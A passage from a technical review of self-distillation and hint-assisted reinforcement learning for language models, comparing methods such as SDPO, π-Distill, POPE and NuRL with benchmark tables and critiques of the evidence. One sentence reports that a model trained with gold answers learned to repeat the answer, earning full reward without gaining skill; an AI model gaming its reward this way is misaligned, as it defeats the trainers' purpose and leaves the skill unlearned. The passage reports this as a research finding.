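Many tasks have no reference solution, but the environment gives feedback on an attempt. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from Hübotter and colleagues, puts that feedback in the teacher's prompt. In one example, Qwen3-8B is asked to write a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." With that feedback in its prompt, the same model assigns less probability to the part of the code that extends the range to n, while its probabilities for the rest barely change.

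In programming tasks, the teacher may see an error message, a failed test, or a different, successful attempt from the same group. Hübotter and colleagues define the loss with reverse KL but use the Jensen-Shannon divergence for stability. They also limit how fast the teacher can change.

Qwen3-8B was trained on 131 programming contest questions from LiveCodeBench. Accuracy was 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many rollouts. Across three ways of stabilising the teacher, the best accuracy within 90 steps ranged from 48.8% to 50.6%, and the average over those steps ranged from 44.4% to 45.6%. Training and evaluation used the same questions, with half of each question's tests providing the feedback and the full set determining the score. The results therefore show how well the model learned to solve these questions,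 but are weaker evidence of how well it would solve new ones.

Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages into a single number per rollout to separate the value of the feedback from the value of a dense signal. This version still beat GRPO, so the feedback helps even without per-token credit. Using the most likely token at each position did better, and using the 100 most likely tokens did better still.

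SDPO can also run without written feedback, by showing the teacher a successful attempt from the same group. If every attempt fails, the teacher has no extra information, much as GRPO has no signal. Hübotter and colleagues tested this version with two models on four science subjects and a tool-use task, and recorded the best accuracy within five hours of training. SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%, and SDPO scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons. Nearly all of the difference comes from chemistry, where OLMo3-7B reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. On the other four tasks, SDPO averaged 67.4% and GRPO 67.1%.

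Written feedback matters most where the model never succeeds. Hübotter and colleagues applied SDPO to programming questions one at a time, choosing questions that the untrained model almost never solved in 64 attempts, and updated the model after each failure. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of finding a solution.

SDPO's advantage over GRPO on LiveCodeBench grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B. Hübotter and colleagues think this is because a weak model can't interpret feedback well enough to teach from it. OPSD, by contrast, helped the smallest model most, perhaps because understanding a worked solution is easier than figuring out a fix from an error message.

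### π-Distill: training both views together

OPSD and SDPO assume that the model can already make good use of the privileged information. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, found that smaller models often have to learn this first. Their method, π-Distill, trains the model with and without the information at the same time. The hinted view π_T writes the rollouts, and training maximises

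J = α J_T + (1 − α) J_S

J_T = E[ R ] − β KL(π_T ‖ π_S)

J_S = E[ (π_S / π_T) R ] − β KL(π_T ‖ π_S)

R is the reward, E is the average over hinted rollouts, and β sets the strength of the penalty. J_T updates the hinted view and J_S updates the unhinted view, π_S. Setting α = 1 gives the hinted update from the previous section plus a penalty, while α = 0 gives the bare update with an importance ratio and a penalty. The KL term is the average hint reliance of the rollouts, so the penalty favours rollouts that the model could also have written without the hint.

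Penaloza and colleagues use the method to train agents, which complete tasks over many steps by calling tools. Companies often hide the reasoning of their strongest models but show their actions, so the privileged information comes from the actions of a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on the same task. It can be a list of tool calls with or without their arguments, or a hint that the trained model writes after reading them. The tests are Travel Planner, where the agent plans trips under constraints, and τ-Bench, where it handles customer service requests. Results for Qwen3-8B, without the privileged information, were:

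| Training | Travel Planner | τ-Bench retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Copying DeepSeek's full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| Self-distillation with a reward | 37.5% | 27.3% |
| π-Distill, α = 0 | 40.7% | 31.1% |
| π-Distill, α = 0.5 | 41.1% | 30.6% |
| π-Distill, α = 1 | 44.1% | 29.7% |

These scores are averages over three runs, each scored by its best three consecutive checkpoints, so they are closer to peak scores than to end-of-training ones. All three settings of π-Distill beat the model that had copied DeepSeek's full reasoning, though the lead on τ-Bench is at most two points and could be chance. The best setting comes within about a point of DeepSeek's 45.0% on Travel Planner, but DeepSeek is still 20 points ahead on τ-Bench.

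The best α depended on the task, which is consistent with the earlier difference between SAGE and P²O over whether to keep the hint in the update. Penaloza and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 to anyone who can't test several values, because it was the worst setting in only one of 16 comparisons. With α = 1, the two views sometimes became nearly identical early in training, and the model learned to ignore the privileged information.

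The method in the self-distillation row adds a reverse-KL penalty to an ordinary reward, whereas OPSD has no reward. On search tasks outside the training domain, this version improved the 8B model but made the 4B model clearly worse. A third model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, failed every task even with the privileged information until the researchers trained it on DeepSeek's full reasoning. The method can teach a model to use hints better, but only if the model already succeeds sometimes.

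### Composer 2.5: correcting one turn

An agent's rollout can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and a single hint at the start does little to correct one bad decision in the middle. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes a more local use of self-distillation in a commercial coding model. Suppose the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives a "Tool not found" error, and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the error hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short reminder of the available tools into the context just before the faulty turn and uses the model's probabilities with that reminder as the teacher. Training moves the student, which is the model without the reminder, towards the teacher on that turn only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the whole rollout.

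Cursor applied this to several behaviours, including coding style and how the model communicates with users. Such behaviours are easy to describe in a sentence but hard to express as a single reward at the end of a task.

Cursor's announcement is good evidence that the method works well enough to use in a large training run, but it doesn't show how much the hints helped. Cursor published benchmark results only for Composer 2.5 as a whole, and the model also trained on harder problems and on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. Cursor doesn't specify the direction of the KL divergence, how it finds faulty turns, or how it writes the hints.

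### When a better teacher makes the student worse

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) shows that moving towards a better teacher can fail to improve the student when training uses reverse KL or the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The counterexample has three possible actions. The last two columns show how fast each action's probability changes under a *natural gradient* step, an idealised update that measures distance by changes in the probabilities rather than in the parameters.

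| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | Change, reverse KL | Change, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.52 | +0.15 |
| Expected reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

The student uses the mediocre action nine times as often as the teacher. Reverse KL mainly lowers the probability of that action, and most of the probability it removes goes to the bad action, so the expected reward falls even though the teacher is better. With the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the expected reward falls less, by about 0.02. Forward KL moves every probability straight towards the teacher's, so the expected reward rises by the full gap between the student and the teacher, 0.05 per unit of step size.

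The example is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks. The teacher takes the bad action more often than the student does, so forward KL also makes that action more likely. The guarantee for forward KL also depends on the idealised step. An ordinary gradient step on the three logits lowers the expected reward here by about 0.05 per unit of step size. A student that could match the teacher exactly would eventually reach an expected reward of 0.325 with any of these divergences. The risk is greater in real training, where the student may stop well short of matching the teacher.

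Agrawal and colleagues also object that these methods give early tokens no credit for what happens later. The loss compares teacher and student at each position but takes the preceding text as given. If an early choice leads to text on which the student and teacher disagree strongly, the update does not discourage that choice. Their method, DistIL, combines forward KL with a term that makes a token less likely when large disagreements tend to follow it. The paper's title refers to DAgger, an older method in which an expert shows a learner what to do in the situations the learner reaches.

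They trained two models on 738 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in all 512 attempts. The table shows average accuracy on five separate mathematics benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from the first 100 steps.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 66.4% |
| GRPO | 55.8% | 66.4% |
| SDPO, reverse KL | 56.1% | 67.3% |
| OPSD, forward KL | 57.1% | 67.4% |
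| DistIL | 58.5% | 68.0% |

The models learned nothing from GRPO because none of their attempts succeeded, while all three forms of self-distillation improved both models. This is direct evidence that self-distillation can improve a model using problems on which every attempt fails, though the gains are small. The direction of the KL made a difference of one point on the smaller model and almost none on the larger one.

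Agrawal and colleagues treat OPSD as a Jensen-Shannon method in their theory, but OPSD's final version uses forward KL, so the three-action objection applies mainly to SDPO. The objection about early tokens applies to both methods. In a separate test on materials science questions, DistIL performed better throughout training than a version without the extra term, which suggests that a good part of its advantage comes from crediting later consequences.

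## Why would practice with hints make a task easier without them, and why might the gains compound?

Every method so far relies on the expectation that successful rollouts with a hint contain something the model can use without one. Xia and colleagues give a mathematical argument for when this should hold, using hint reliance, which is the log of the ratio between a rollout's probability with the hint and its probability without it.

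### Hint reliance and unhinted success

Let P_h(τ) be the probability that the policy writes rollout τ when it sees the hint, and P(τ) the probability that it writes τ without the hint. Adding these up over all correct rollouts gives the two success rates, p_h and p. The probability of any one correct rollout is therefore the success rate times that rollout's share of the successes:

P_h(τ) = p_h · P_h(τ | correct)

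P(τ) = p · P(τ | correct)

Dividing the first line by the second and taking logs splits the rollout's hint reliance in two:

log( P_h(τ) / P(τ) ) = log( p_h / p ) + log( P_h(τ | correct) / P(τ | correct) )

Now average over the correct rollouts that the policy writes with the hint, and call the average reliance ρ. The first term is the same for every rollout, and the average of the second is a KL divergence:

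ρ = log( p_h / p ) + KL( P_h(· | correct) ‖ P(· | correct) )

A KL divergence is never negative, so ρ is at least log(p_h / p). Rearranging gives a lower limit on the success rate without the hint:

p ≥ p_h · e^(−ρ)

If the model succeeds half the time with a hint and the average reliance is 1, it must succeed at least 0.5 × e^(−1), or 18%, of the time without the hint. With an average reliance of 5, that minimum falls to 0.3%.

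To see where the KL term comes from, suppose the base-b problem has only two correct rollouts, one that cancels the b and one that tests bases until it finds the two that work.

| Correct rollout | Probability with the hint | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the b | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Test bases one by one | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Total success rate | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Cancelling makes up 90% of the successes with the hint, so the average reliance is 0.9 ln 45 + 0.1 ln 1.25, or about 3.45. The higher success rate accounts for ln 10, or about 2.30, of this. The other 1.15 arises because the hint also changes which correct solution the model tends to write. The bound guarantees a success rate of at least 1.6% without the hint, and the true rate is 5%.

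### What the bound does not establish

Xia and colleagues conclude that hints with low reliance transfer better, but the identity limits how low reliance can go. If a hint lifts a task from p = 0.001 to p_h = 0.5, its average reliance is at least ln 500, or about 6.2 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), however well someone words it. The model therefore has to rely on any hint that makes a nearly hopeless task solvable. The guarantee is strongest on tasks where the model needs the hint least. For example, if a hint has p_h = 0.5 and a reliance of 1, the model already solves the task at least 18% of the time without it, and eight unaided attempts would all fail at most one time in five.

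The bound also describes the model before the update. Both success rates come from the same parameters, and p is a fixed number that a trainer could estimate by sampling without any hint at all. Two hints for the same task may have very different reliance, but p is the same for both. What matters for training is how much p changes. For a small step of size η along the gradient of the hinted success rate, the change is roughly

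Δp ≈ η ∇p_h · ∇p

This product is large when the same parameter changes help with both prompts, and it can be zero or negative. The bound doesn't determine its value. Low reliance makes a positive value more plausible, because the update then reinforces text the model might also write without the hint, but this is only an intuition about transfer.

In practice, Xia and colleagues divide each rollout's reliance by its length, because long rollouts would otherwise look more dependent on the hint just because of their length. The guarantee no longer holds after this division. A rollout of 2,000 tokens with a total reliance of 6.2 has a normalised reliance of 0.0031. Putting that into the bound with p_h = 0.5 would give p ≥ 0.498 for a task whose true success rate is 0.001. It would also lower the hint's score by only about 1%, since their formula multiplies the score by e^(−reliance/0.3).

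The normalised measure may still be useful for ranking hints. Xia and colleagues use it to train a second model that writes the hints, and penalising reliance raised the average accuracy of the model being taught from 23.7% to 24.6% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 42.7% to 44.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. A penalty of 1% could hardly have had that effect, so reliance in real rollouts is probably far above the minimum. Some of the excess comes from wording. Xia and colleagues found that introducing a hint with "Here is a hint to help you", as SAGE does, raises reliance because the model then writes phrases like "Given the hint", which it would rarely write without one.

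### POPE: learning the end of a solution first

Qu and colleagues give a more concrete account of transfer with their method, POPE. They collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. They train on two versions of each problem, one unchanged and one with the opening of a human-written solution. For the second version, they instruct the model to study the partial solution, identify the steps it already contains, and continue from there. If no prefix leads to a success, they use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. POPE updates the model on these hinted attempts.

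The explanation treats a solution as a path through intermediate states. The model can finish the problem fairly often from some of these states, but it rarely reaches them from the start and gets no reward for reaching them. A prefix, which supplies the first part of a solution, puts the model in such a state. Training on hinted rollouts makes the model better at finishing from there. If it then reaches the state even once without a hint, it is more likely to solve the problem and earn a reward that reinforces the steps that led there.

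In the earlier base-b problem, a model working without hints might write both expansions correctly 2% of the time and finish from there 5% of the time. Its success rate would be 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Hinted practice that starts from the two expansions might raise the second rate to 50%. The unhinted success rate would then be ten times higher, at 0.01, even though this practice hasn't trained the model to write the expansions. A group of eight unhinted attempts would contain at least one success about 8% of the time instead of 0.8%, and each success would also train the model to write the expansions. But if the model never wrote the expansions correctly without hints, getting better at finishing from them would not raise its unhinted success rate.

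Qu and colleagues think the reasoning style of these models makes the opening easier to reach. A model that reasons at length tends to restate what it has been given, check it and backtrack. In hinted rollouts it therefore goes back over steps from the prefix in its own words, and the update reinforces those steps too. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier version of the work, calls this gluing. The unhinted model begins by restating the problem, as it did in hinted training, and its learned next-token probabilities then help supply the missing steps.

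They tested this by changing the instruction to tell the model to use the partial solution silently and never repeat, paraphrase or mention it. If revisiting the prefix is how the model gets better at the opening, this change should weaken transfer. It did. The model solved more problems with the prefix but had a lower pass@32 without it. The result fits the account well, but telling the model to work silently also makes hinted rollouts less like ordinary ones in other ways, which could also reduce transfer.

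A comparison of solutions to one inequality problem only partly supports the account. Without a hint, the model trained with the normal instruction used the human solution's general approach of looking for extreme cases, while the model trained with the silent instruction did not. But neither model used the decisive step, the geometric sequence that the prefix introduced.

The length of the prefix matters too. In the earlier version, giving the first quarter of the solution for every problem reduced the number of unsolved problems no faster than training without hints. The shortest prefix that reached a 30% success rate over 16 attempts worked best. This fits the account, because after training with a long prefix, a model without hints must write more of the solution itself before it reaches anything familiar. The researchers instead suspect that long prefixes make some problems so easy that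 those problems dominate training.

The final version reports these results for models tested without hints:

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
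| Hard and 256 easy, with hints | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

The hard set consists of training problems, so its columns measure how well the model learned what it practised. When the model trains only on hard problems, training without hints already gives most of the improvement in pass@1, and hints add two points. Hints add ten points to pass@16, so they mainly helped the model solve more of the problems at least occasionally. They make a much bigger difference when the training mixture includes many easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems, pass@1 on the hard set is 2.2% without hints and 14.0% with them.

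The untrained model scored 7.4% on problems it had failed 128 times in a row, solving some of them within 16 further attempts. Many of the problems called unsolvable in this research are probably just very unlikely to be solved on any one attempt.

### How the gains could compound

A single round of hinted training is useful even if it only moves a task from nearly impossible to occasionally solved. Suppose it raises the success rate without hints from p = 0.001 to p = 0.05. A group of eight unhinted attempts then contains both successes and failures 34% of the time, up from 0.8%. Plain GRPO can continue training from there without further hints and might raise the success rate to 0.5.

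Suppose a related task needs the same skill plus another step that the model gets right 10% of the time. If the two are independent, the model's success rate on the related task rises from 0.0001 at the start to 0.005 after the hinted round and 0.05 after plain reinforcement learning. The first task had that same success rate after its hinted round, so GRPO can now work on the related task even though nobody wrote a hint for it. Once the model has mastered the related task, its success rate on tasks that need both skills and a third rises in the same way. The stronger model may also write better hints for the remaining tasks. Lu and colleagues saw the set of unsolved tasks shrink as P²O improved its templates alongside the model.

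Practice with hints first requires a hint that works. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of attempts, replacing some unhinted attempts with hinted ones makes at least one success more likely exactly when the hinted success rate is higher than the unhinted one. With an unhinted success rate of p = 0.001 and a hinted rate of 0.3, eight attempts of each kind have a 94% chance of at least one success, compared with 1.6% for sixteen unhinted attempts. The condition is easy to meet when there is a reference solution to draw a hint from. Such solutions become scarcer as tasks get harder, and a model that writes its own without a reference solution may not produce useful hints.

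Success with hints also has to carry over to attempts without them. The reliance bound doesn't support the example's assumed jump from 0.001 to 0.05. In POPE, average pass@1 on the hard set rose from 0.6% to 15.5%, which makes jumps of that size believable, though training without hints reached 13.6% on the same problems.

Plain reinforcement learning then has to produce further improvement, which won't necessarily happen for a task at 0.05 in a large mixture. The mixture with 1,000 easy problems shows that hard tasks can do very badly when easier ones compete for the same parameters. Keeping hints in that mixture prevented most of the damage, which suggests that a loop would need to keep using hints for longer than the example assumes. The model must also retain earlier skills while it learns new ones.

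The weakest assumption is that learning one task brings related tasks within reach. Qu and colleagues found little transfer of this kind when they trained on mixtures of easy and hard problems. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) tested transfer from hinted training more directly, using programming-style hints that gave pseudocode or named the key algorithmic idea. The hinted runs took 60 to 70 steps to reach a given success rate on the training task, while the run without hints took 170. At that success rate, all the runs did about equally well on close variants of the task, but the hinted runs did worse on more distant ones. This may be because a hint leads the model straight to one solution, so it learns less from exploring the problem.

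POPE's hints improved accuracy on HMMT problems that were not in the training data by 3.4 points with the largest training mixture and by 6.8 points when the model trained on hard problems alone, so some of what the model learns with hints does carry over to new problems. For gains to compound rather than just add up, this transfer has to be strong enough to keep the feedback loop going.

In a rough model, how far the gains compound depends on r, the average number of further tasks that each newly learned task brings into reach. If hints unlock 100 tasks and r is 0.5, those tasks bring in 50 more, then 25, and so on, for a total of 200. The total is twice what the hints unlock directly, but progress eventually stops unless someone supplies new hints. If r is 1.2, successive rounds add 120, 144 and 173 tasks, and growth continues until something else limits it. The experiments above show that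 r is above zero in some settings, but none of them estimates it, and a single benchmark gain isn't enough to tell whether r is 0.5 or 1.2.

### Is it new ability?

Whether hinted training can keep extending what a model does depends partly on whether it adds ability or makes existing ability easier to use. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) strictly defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Training expands the boundary if the trained model can solve a problem outside the original model's set, and it improves efficiency if the trained model solves problems inside that set more reliably.

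Taken literally, this definition makes expansion almost impossible. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so it would eventually write any correct solution that fits within the length limit, unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely tokens. The move from a success rate of 0.001 to 0.05 is then only an efficiency gain, even though it reduces the expected attempts per success from 1,000 to 20. Researchers instead use pass@k for a large but finite k. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats this as a practical stand-in and warns against equating it with what a model can reach by reasoning.

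In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) used this measure to argue that hints do extend a model's limits. Their method, NuRL, gives the model a question and its correct answer. The model explains why the answer is right, then condenses the explanation into a hint that names the knowledge needed but not the answer. Training uses ordinary GRPO until progress stops. After that, whenever all eight attempts at a problem fail, the model makes seven new attempts with the hint and one without it, which makes it less likely that the whole group succeeds.

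NuRL beat GRPO's average accuracy on six benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.8 points, depending on the model. On the training problems for Qwen3-4B, the share with at least one success in a group rose from 66% to 70%, while under GRPO it stayed around 66%. The results for 1,024 attempts, all with Llama-3.2-3B, are more striking:

| Benchmark | Untrained, pass@1024 | NuRL, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.4% | No improvement |
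| Date Understanding | 85.4% | 94.0% |
| GPQA | 67.2% | 69.7% |

GRPO did not raise the figure on MATH-500 either, made little or no difference on Date Understanding, and lowered it to 63.4% on GPQA. NuRL reached 95.2% on GPQA when a stronger model, o4-mini, wrote the hints.

These figures are weaker evidence of new ability than they look. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, and a program that picked one at random 1,024 times would almost certainly hit the right answer to every question. The untrained model scored 67%, so on a third of the questions it never gave the correct option. Training could raise this score by making the model vary its answers more, without teaching it any science. Date Understanding is normally multiple choice as well. MATH-500 is the only one of the three benchmarks where guessing is hopeless, and it had almost no room for improvement. The rise on GPQA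 with self-written hints is also only about five questions out of 198.

NuRL's comparison of hints supports the idea that the model must be able to use what it learns without hints. The more a hint revealed about the answer, the worse the model did later. Showing the correct answer gave the worst results, even though the prompt told the model to reason for itself and not accept the answer blindly. The model learned to repeat the answer, which earns full reward in training but doesn't help in a test, where it isn't given the answer. STaR also showed the model the answer but benefited from doing so, so the harm probably depends on how training uses the resulting rollouts.

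### The case that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens

Many researchers think that reinforcement learning mainly concentrates a model's probability on solutions it could already find. The typical evidence is that a trained model beats its untrained version on the first attempt but loses when both get many attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, though on a 30-problem test that drop would be a single problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right only after training, and found that the untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts. However, the untrained model already succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so it could solve these problems fairly often before training. The paper also concludes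 that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It compares 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the reasoning models they were trained from, and divides each gain in accuracy into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and *reach*. Reach is the trained model's score on problems that the original model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the original model's score on problems that the trained model finished and got wrong in all eight. The second score is subtracted because either model can fail eight times by chance.

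Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. After more sampling and a reading of the solutions, only five still showed a real difference between the models. In many of the other cases, the original model solved the problem when given 56 more attempts. The main physics set could reveal only limited reach because it included only problems that the controlled experiment's starting model solved at least sometimes, but reach was also at most 1.8 points on a harder, unfiltered set.

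Two of the 20 models, QuestA and KnowRL, came from hint-assisted training, and their reach was at most 1.8 points. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that hints add much new ability. Yang measured performance on problems other than the training problems, so hints may still make particular training problems solvable, as POPE and NuRL found. Compounding, however, depends on improvement on other problems.

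There is also evidence against sharpening as the full explanation. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Base with power sampling, which draws from the base model but strongly favours rollouts that were already likely. Reinforcement learning had raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, but power sampling gave no consistent gain on such problems. The test was imperfect, because the share of power-sampled rollouts with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

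They then let the untrained model write the solutions, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the untrained model's. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Using the untrained model's own most likely token at those positions recovered much less, so training had changed which token was most likely at a few decisive points, rather than just making the model choose its earlier top token more often. The untrained model could already write the rest of the solution.

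Getting better at steps a model can already do can also let it solve problems it almost never solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new composite abilities this way. If a solution has ten independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time. Training has only sharpened the individual steps, but most people would call solving the whole problem a new ability. The argument that gains compound requires only this kind of improvement, provided the steps recur in other problems.

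*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, whose developers argue that very long training lets a model solve some problems that extensive sampling from the original model did not. Yang found that on physics, the whole gain of a later version, ProRL v2, came from finishing within its 8,000-token limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes training's usual failure to expand the set of problems a model can solve to advantage collapse. Under this explanation, results from plain reinforcement learning don't show what training could do if something supplied the missing successes. A hint drawn from a reference solution supplies them, along with information that the model's own attempts lack.

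Yang tried that remedy on a small scale, training an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved. The physical setup was supplied in five ways, including hints and a teacher's derivation. Once the model had solved a problem for the first time, reward raised its success rate on that problem. But on new problems, supplying the setup showed no improvement over plain reinforcement learning. The gain from plain reinforcement learning on those problems came from the model finishing its answers more often. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect, but a large value of r should have been easier to see.

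## Which hints teach the most, and how much of the gain do they cause?

A trainer can turn a reference solution into many different hints. The effect of the choice of hint is easiest to study in distillation, where the hint appears only in the teacher's prompt. Researchers can then change the hint while keeping the student, the problems and the loss the same.

### From a bare answer to a worked solution

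In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with four kinds of hint and without hints. GPT-5.4 wrote the step-by-step hints. They tested the trained models on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and LiveBench, a broad test of general ability.

| Hint in training | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| No hint | 63.0 | 39.4 |
| Steps with worked execution | 63.1 | 38.9 |
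| Short summary | 65.8 | 43.6 |
| Steps without execution | 71.3 | 49.8 |

The best hint lists what to do at each step and leaves the calculation to the model. For the base-b problem, the steps might be to write both numerals in terms of b, remove b from the division, and list the divisors that are large enough. Training with the final answer left the student slightly below its untrained C-Eval score of 60.4, which fits NuRL's finding that gold answers make the worst hints.

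The 8.3-point lead over no hint is large, but the teacher was the bigger Qwen3-8B, so this was not self-distillation. The lead also depends on Yu and colleagues' method. Both models see the hint, and the student learns most from the teacher where the two still disagree, since the hint alone can't explain that disagreement. When they gave the teacher hints in ordinary distillation, the student improved slightly faster at first and got worse later. Their method also needs a hint to work as designed, which may have lowered the score of the run without one. Ordinary distillation from the same teacher without hints scored 65.2 on C-Eval, and the lead over that run is 6.1 points.

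In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with true self-distillation on three sizes of Qwen3. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, using the best checkpoint for each test. The examples are invented.

| What the teacher sees | Example for the base-b problem | Average length in tokens | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
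| Full solution | The derivation, down to 70 | 657 | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Named strategy | Polynomial division with remainder | 39 | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | Which divisors of a fixed number are large enough? | 25 | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | Number theory, numeral bases | 18 | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer | 70 | – | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |
| No training | – | – | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |

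The smallest model did best with the full solution, and the two larger ones with a short hint. Tian and colleagues suggest that a weak model may be unable to work out the procedure from a short hint, while a stronger one does worse when the full solution ties it to a single derivation. The differences are small. Across three training runs, averaged over all checkpoints, the category hint beat the full solution by 1.0 points at 4B and 0.6 at 8B, but trailed it by 0.3 at 1.7B. The strategy hint's larger lead at 8B comes from a single run. On four further tests, covering multilingual mathematics, science and logic puzzles, no kind of hint was consistently best.

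An 18-token label does as well as a 657-token solution, which is odd because the model could probably work out the label from the problem. Either very abstract hints are surprisingly powerful, or something other than the hint causes most of the gain. Tian and colleagues did not train a student with a teacher that had no hint, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

### A critique that follows the student's attempt

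In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) fitted the hint to each attempt. A larger model, QwQ-32B, reads the reference solution and the student's attempt. It copies the student's correct steps word for word, rewrites the first wrong step, and continues to the answer in the student's style. For example, if the student correctly expands 17 in base b as b + 7 but then gets 97 wrong, the hint keeps the first expansion, corrects the second to 9b + 7, and continues from there.

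Qwen3-1.7B solved 35.8% of test attempts when the teacher saw the critique, compared with 30.6% when the teacher saw the reference solution and 19.7% with GRPO. The per-token advantages may explain the difference. A teacher with the reference solution lowered the probability of almost every token, even in an entirely correct attempt, because the reference is worded differently. A teacher with the critique raised the probability of tokens in correct steps and sharply lowered it for tokens at the error.

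The teacher's token probabilities depended on whether the critic copied the student's text. If the critic said a step was correct without quoting it, the teacher still made the student's tokens in that step less likely. The teacher also made wrong tokens more likely when the critic quoted a wrong step before correcting it. Kara and Ersoy attribute this to language models' tendency to continue text that has already appeared in the prompt.

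The critique reveals at least as much as a reference solution, because it usually includes the final answer. Its advantage must therefore come from how well it fits the attempt, or from the skill of the 32B critic. The evidence is thin. Kara and Ersoy trained one small model on 282 problems, tested it on 30, and used those same 30 to pick the best checkpoint. The 16-point lead over GRPO is even harder to attribute to hints because, as in OPSD, the teacher ran in thinking mode and the student did not, while GRPO had no such teacher.

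### Why a hint that helps in the prompt may not teach

The obvious way to judge a hint is to put it in the prompt and see how much more often the model succeeds:

U = success rate with the hint − success rate without it

By this measure, the hint "the answer is 70" is close to perfect. But a self-distillation teacher only scores what the student wrote, and the answer may not help with that. A teacher given 70 can score a wrong final number lower, but it may still score cancelling b and testing bases one by one the same, even though that much earlier choice decided whether the attempt succeeded.

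In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested how well models solve problems and judge partial attempts when given a worked solution. On problems it had failed 12 times, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 64.2% of new attempts with the solution and 1.1% without it. But when asked whether partial attempts contained a mistake, the models caught only 13% to 25.5% of the flawed ones, even with the solution in the prompt. The two larger models caught fewer with the solution than without it.

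Spotting an error in words is a different task from scoring tokens, so Qiu and Agarwal also compared the continuations that the student and the informed teacher preferred after an error. The teacher's choice raised the share of correct answers by 5.7 points at 1.7B but made almost no difference at 4B and 8B.

In *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026) asked whether any measure taken before training predicts how well a hint will teach. They tried 16 kinds of hint with three Qwen3 models on three agent benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in text), AppWorld (tasks across simulated apps) and τ²-bench retail (customer service). For each of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, they calculated the rank correlation between a measure and the result of training. A correlation of 1 means the measure ranks the hints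 in the same order as the training results.

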